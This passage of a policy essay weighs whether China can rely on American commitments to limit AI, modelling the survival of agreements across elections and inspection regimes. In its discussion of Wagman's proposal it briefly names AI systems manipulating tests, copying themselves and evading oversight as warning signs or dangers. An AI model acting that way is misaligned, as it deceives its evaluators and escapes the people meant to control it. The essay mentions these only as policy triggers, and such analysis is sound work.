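| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Domestic order, not an international promise | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed but not ratified | Yes | Not binding on the United States |
| Biden–Xi understanding on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Political commitment | A sentence in the White House's summary | No announced reversal |
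| AI dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Political commitment | Separate statements that match | Few details on how the channel would work |
| Trump–Xi understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Political commitment at most | Apparently none | Two weeks old |

### The case for discounting American promises

A skeptical official in Beijing could argue as follows:

1. The United States has left major agreements easily, sometimes while the other side was complying.
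2. Its promises on AI take the weakest legal forms.
3. The next president may turn against them, and so may the president who made them.
4. Leaving a real limit on AI could bring a large advantage quickly.

China should therefore give little weight to an American promise to limit AI.

The exits from the Iran deal and the ABM Treaty show that a president can leave an agreement with a rival whenever he wants to, even if the rival is complying. But the United States has kept most of its agreements, so these exits don't show that presidents usually want to leave. They are therefore not enough to justify skepticism about American commitments on AI.

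A defender can answer the second premise by saying that modest promises don't need a strong legal form. Lonergan classes the September dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to become more transparent to each other and avoid an accidental war. They come with no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either country's AI. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum that never went to the Senate, and the hotline outlasted the Soviet Union.

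This reply works for the incident channel. A president gains almost nothing by abolishing a hotline, so it doesn't need much legal protection. The greater danger is that one side stops answering, and it may not be the United States. China suspended several military channels in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and agreed to restore them only in November 2023. But the hotline is a poor precedent for a promise not to build something useful. The United States has not yet put a limit on AI into any legal form, weak or strong, so the second premise is a prediction that it would use a weak one. That prediction is reasonable, because a treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, and those have long been hard to get.

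### Would a new president keep them?

The best evidence against the third premise is the similarity between the 2024 and 2026 understandings. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, yet by Bessent's account he later accepted a version of Biden's promise to Xi that covers major military operations of any kind, not only nuclear weapons. This suggests that some limits on military AI appeal to presidents of both parties.

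It is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Lonergan thinks the September 2026 statement that people must keep AI under control echoes the 2024 wording, but that statement comes from the Chinese account of the meeting. The parts of the American account she quotes cover only the dialogue and the incident channel. The evidence of continuity on the American side comes mostly from Bessent's interview. The promise was also easy to keep, because no American president wants a computer deciding to launch nuclear weapons. Trump's willingness to keep it therefore tells us little about whether he or his successor would keep a limit that slowed American companies.

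Public opinion may do more to make American commitments last. ABC News reports that Americans were growing more worried about an AI catastrophe even before the September summit. Neither party has yet made opposition to AI limits part of its identity, as Republicans did with opposition to the Iran deal. A president who left an agreement on AI safety might therefore annoy some of his own voters as well as the other party's.

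But someone who worries about AI may dislike a deal with China. Party opinion can also change quickly once a president takes a side, as Republican support for the Paris Agreement did in early 2025. Public concern would therefore best protect a limit on AI if it led Congress to write the limit into law before it became a campaign issue.

The same president could also change his mind. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*. Earlier that month, he had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins." With Iran, he revoked an oil license within weeks of promising it, after accusing Iran of attacks on shipping. The two remaining years of his term therefore carry some risk for China, though less than a change of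 president would.

### What the United States could gain by leaving

A government is most likely to drop a promise when keeping it means giving up a lot. President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, which limited missile defenses, in 2002, but 15 years later the country still had only 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Leaving an agreement that limits AI could bring benefits much sooner. If the agreement capped the size of training runs, AI companies would already have the chips, data centers and engineers for a larger run. They could start it on the day the limit ended and might finish within months.

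However, an open exit would also free China to resume, and if both countries resumed at once, the United States would gain only whatever head start it had. Washington would still value that lead. Bessent said after the Shenzhen meeting that staying ahead was American companies' best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, and the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips that same week. The temptation to leave would grow with the American lead, because a country has more reason to restart a race it expects to win.

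How much a president would gain by abandoning a limit on AI also depends on what the limit forbids. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that neither country would benefit from losing control of an AI system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help make biological weapons. If a limit prevented only that kind of disaster, a president would gain nothing by leaving it. In practice, it would probably also delay systems useful for medicine, industry and war, and a president who thought the danger small would see that delay as pure loss.

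The fourth premise therefore depends on how dangerous American leaders believe advanced AI to be. The analysts ABC News interviewed disagreed about that. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but had publicly tied AI to global competition. "That makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together," she said.

The AI companies offer some evidence that restraint is possible under competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced that the company would slow its AI development as a precaution, and Sam Altman also slowed development at OpenAI. Both companies had much to lose by falling behind. But Amodei warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security, and a president could use the same argument to leave an agreement.

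### Can inspection replace trust?

Wagman accepts that the two countries don't trust each other and designs her proposal accordingly. In her view, restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also restrained. She thinks the two governments should agree in advance on warning signs instead of trying to set a permanent speed limit for AI. These signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or unusual jumps in the use of computing power. If the signs showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than the safeguards against it, both countries would pause specified kinds of development.

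Wagman concedes that nobody can verify such a pact perfectly, so she aims only to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each government prefers to comply. She once led Israel's authority against money laundering, whose officials also have to work with incomplete information from countries they don't trust.

Chinese inspections of American data centers would reduce the risk that the United States would secretly train a forbidden system while staying in the agreement. They would do little to prevent an open exit, but if inspectors could see that the data centers were idle when the exit was announced, China would know that it had not already fallen behind.

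Another weakness of Wagman's design is that its limits would require almost no sacrifice until the warning signs appeared, and then suddenly a large one. The two governments might comply easily for five years and come to see each other as reliable, without ever testing whether either would stop when its companies were close to a breakthrough. A pact that required a small but real sacrifice every year, such as leaving some computing power unused, would give each side better evidence about the other.

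### A rough estimate of survival

A simple calculation shows how much these judgments matter. Suppose each presidential election has a 50 percent chance of bringing the other party to power. Suppose also that a president from the other party leaves the agreement 40 percent of the time, and that a president from the same party leaves it 10 percent of the time. The chance of an exit after any one election is then:

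0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25

The agreement has a 75 percent chance of surviving one election. If the odds stay the same each time, it has a 56 percent chance of surviving two (0.75 × 0.75) and a 42 percent chance of surviving three.

These inputs are guesses, and the 10 percent figure has the least evidence behind it, but the record gives some idea of whether they are reasonable. The White House changed parties in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024, or 58 percent, and in each of the last three. Counting each agreement separately, it changed parties 13 times while the five agreements were in force, and the new president left in six of those cases, or 46 percent. That rate is probably too high for agreements in general, because these five became famous because they ended. Adding New START, which survived three changes of party, and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which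 has survived five since it took effect in 1997, lowers the figure to six in 21, or 29 percent.

The next table varies the inputs. A period of twenty years contains five elections.

| Assumption | Chance of exit after turnover | Chance of exit without turnover | Survives one election | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 10% | 75% | 56% | 42% | 24% |
| Both parties support the agreement | 15% | 5% | 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% |
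| The other party opposes it | 80% | 10% | 55% | 30% | 17% | 5% |
| Starting case, but turnover is 70% likely | 40% | 10% | 69% | 48% | 33% | 16% |

Support from both parties makes the largest difference. An agreement that one party opposes has a 5 percent chance of lasting through five elections, compared with 59 percent for one that both parties support. The odds of turnover matter much less. A Chinese analyst would therefore learn more from studying each party's view of an agreement than from studying election polls.

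The calculation assumes that an agreement has the same chance of ending after every election, which is too pessimistic about agreements that have already lasted. Suppose there are two kinds of agreement, equally common. Sturdy ones have a 5 percent chance of ending after each election, and fragile ones have a 45 percent chance. On average, 75 percent still survive the first election, as in the original calculation. But most of those that end are fragile, so the survivors are sturdier on average than the original group. After three elections 51 percent remain, compared with 42 percent in the original calculation, and after five elections 41 percent remain, compared with 24 percent. A rival that doesn't know which kind of agreement it has should become more confident each time a new president keeps it.

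Which party makes the promise also matters. No Democrat who succeeded a Republican left any of the five agreements, while Republicans who succeeded Democrats usually did. Suppose that a Democrat who succeeds a Republican leaves 5 percent of the time, a Republican who succeeds a Democrat leaves 60 percent of the time, and a president who succeeds one from the same party leaves 10 percent of the time. If each party has an even chance of winning every election, a promise Trump made now would have a 92.5 percent chance of surviving the 2028 election. A promise a Democrat made in 2029 would have a 65 percent chance of surviving the 2032 election. After three elections, the gap would narrow to 55 percent for Trump's promise and 36 percent for the Democrat's, because both promises eventually face a Republican who has replaced a Democrat.

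This gives China a reason to prefer a deal with Trump, if he would agree to one, to waiting for a Democrat who might offer better terms. The reason is not conclusive, because no Democrat has yet had to decide whether to keep a Trump agreement with China on AI, and a Democrat elected in 2028 might think Trump had conceded too much.

### Two years and twenty years

None of these figures includes exits between elections, so they overstate the chance that a commitment will last. The June 2026 memorandum with Iran, for example, quickly broke down under the president who had signed it. Judged by these figures alone, a promise made in December 2026 would be certain to last two years, because the next president doesn't take office until January 2029.

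If there is also a 5 percent chance each year that the sitting president leaves the agreement or stops carrying it out, a promise made in December 2026 would have a 90 percent chance of lasting two years (0.95 × 0.95). This figure is the same for every row of the table because the presidency does not change hands in those two years. Over twenty years, the chance in the starting case would fall from 24 percent to 9 percent. It would be 21 percent for an agreement that both parties supported and 2 percent for one that the other party opposed.

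The date of a promise can matter as much as its length. If the United States made the same two-year promise a year later, in December 2027, the two years would include the January 2029 inauguration, and the promise's chance of lasting would drop from 90 percent to 68 percent. Negotiators who want a two-year trial of some AI limit would do better to start it soon after an inauguration than shortly before an election.

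The yearly risk would probably not stay at 5 percent. It would rise if American companies came close to building a system likely to provide a decisive military advantage, or if Washington suspected China of cheating. It might fall if a serious accident made the dangers of AI obvious. The twenty-year figures are therefore much less reliable than the two-year ones, and the estimates are too rough to distinguish a 9 percent chance from a 15 percent one.

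### How much durability is enough

The more a rival would lose from a broken promise, the more reliable the promise has to be. Suppose that by relying on an American promise, China gains G if the United States keeps it and loses L if it doesn't. Relying on the promise is worthwhile if the chance that the United States keeps it is greater than L / (G + L).

The incident channel easily meets this standard, because China would lose only some time and a little information if the Americans stopped answering. If that loss is 1 and the gain from a working channel is 10, joining is worthwhile for China as long as the channel has at least about a 9 percent chance of working.

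A promise to delay a military AI system for two years is much riskier for China. If China gains 10 when both countries wait but loses 30 when the United States uses the time to pull ahead, accepting the deal makes sense only if the promise has at least a 75 percent chance of holding. On the estimates above, a promise made in December 2026 would meet that threshold, with a 90 percent chance of holding, but one made in December 2027 would not, with a 68 percent chance.

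Inspection would reduce China's loss from a broken promise. If it gave China enough warning to cut that loss from 30 to 10, the required chance of the promise being kept would fall to 50 percent, and both promises would meet that requirement. The later promise would then be worth relying on even if inspection did not make the next president more likely to keep it.

This rule treats a promise as either a complete success or a complete failure, although an agreement that ends in its eighth year has still provided eight years of benefits. It is therefore too strict for arrangements that bring benefits every year, such as regular exchanges about testing methods. The rule is a better guide when one side has to give up something it can't recover. For example, China could not take back its methods for testing military AI once American officials had seen them, whereas a Chinese company could restart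 a delayed training run.
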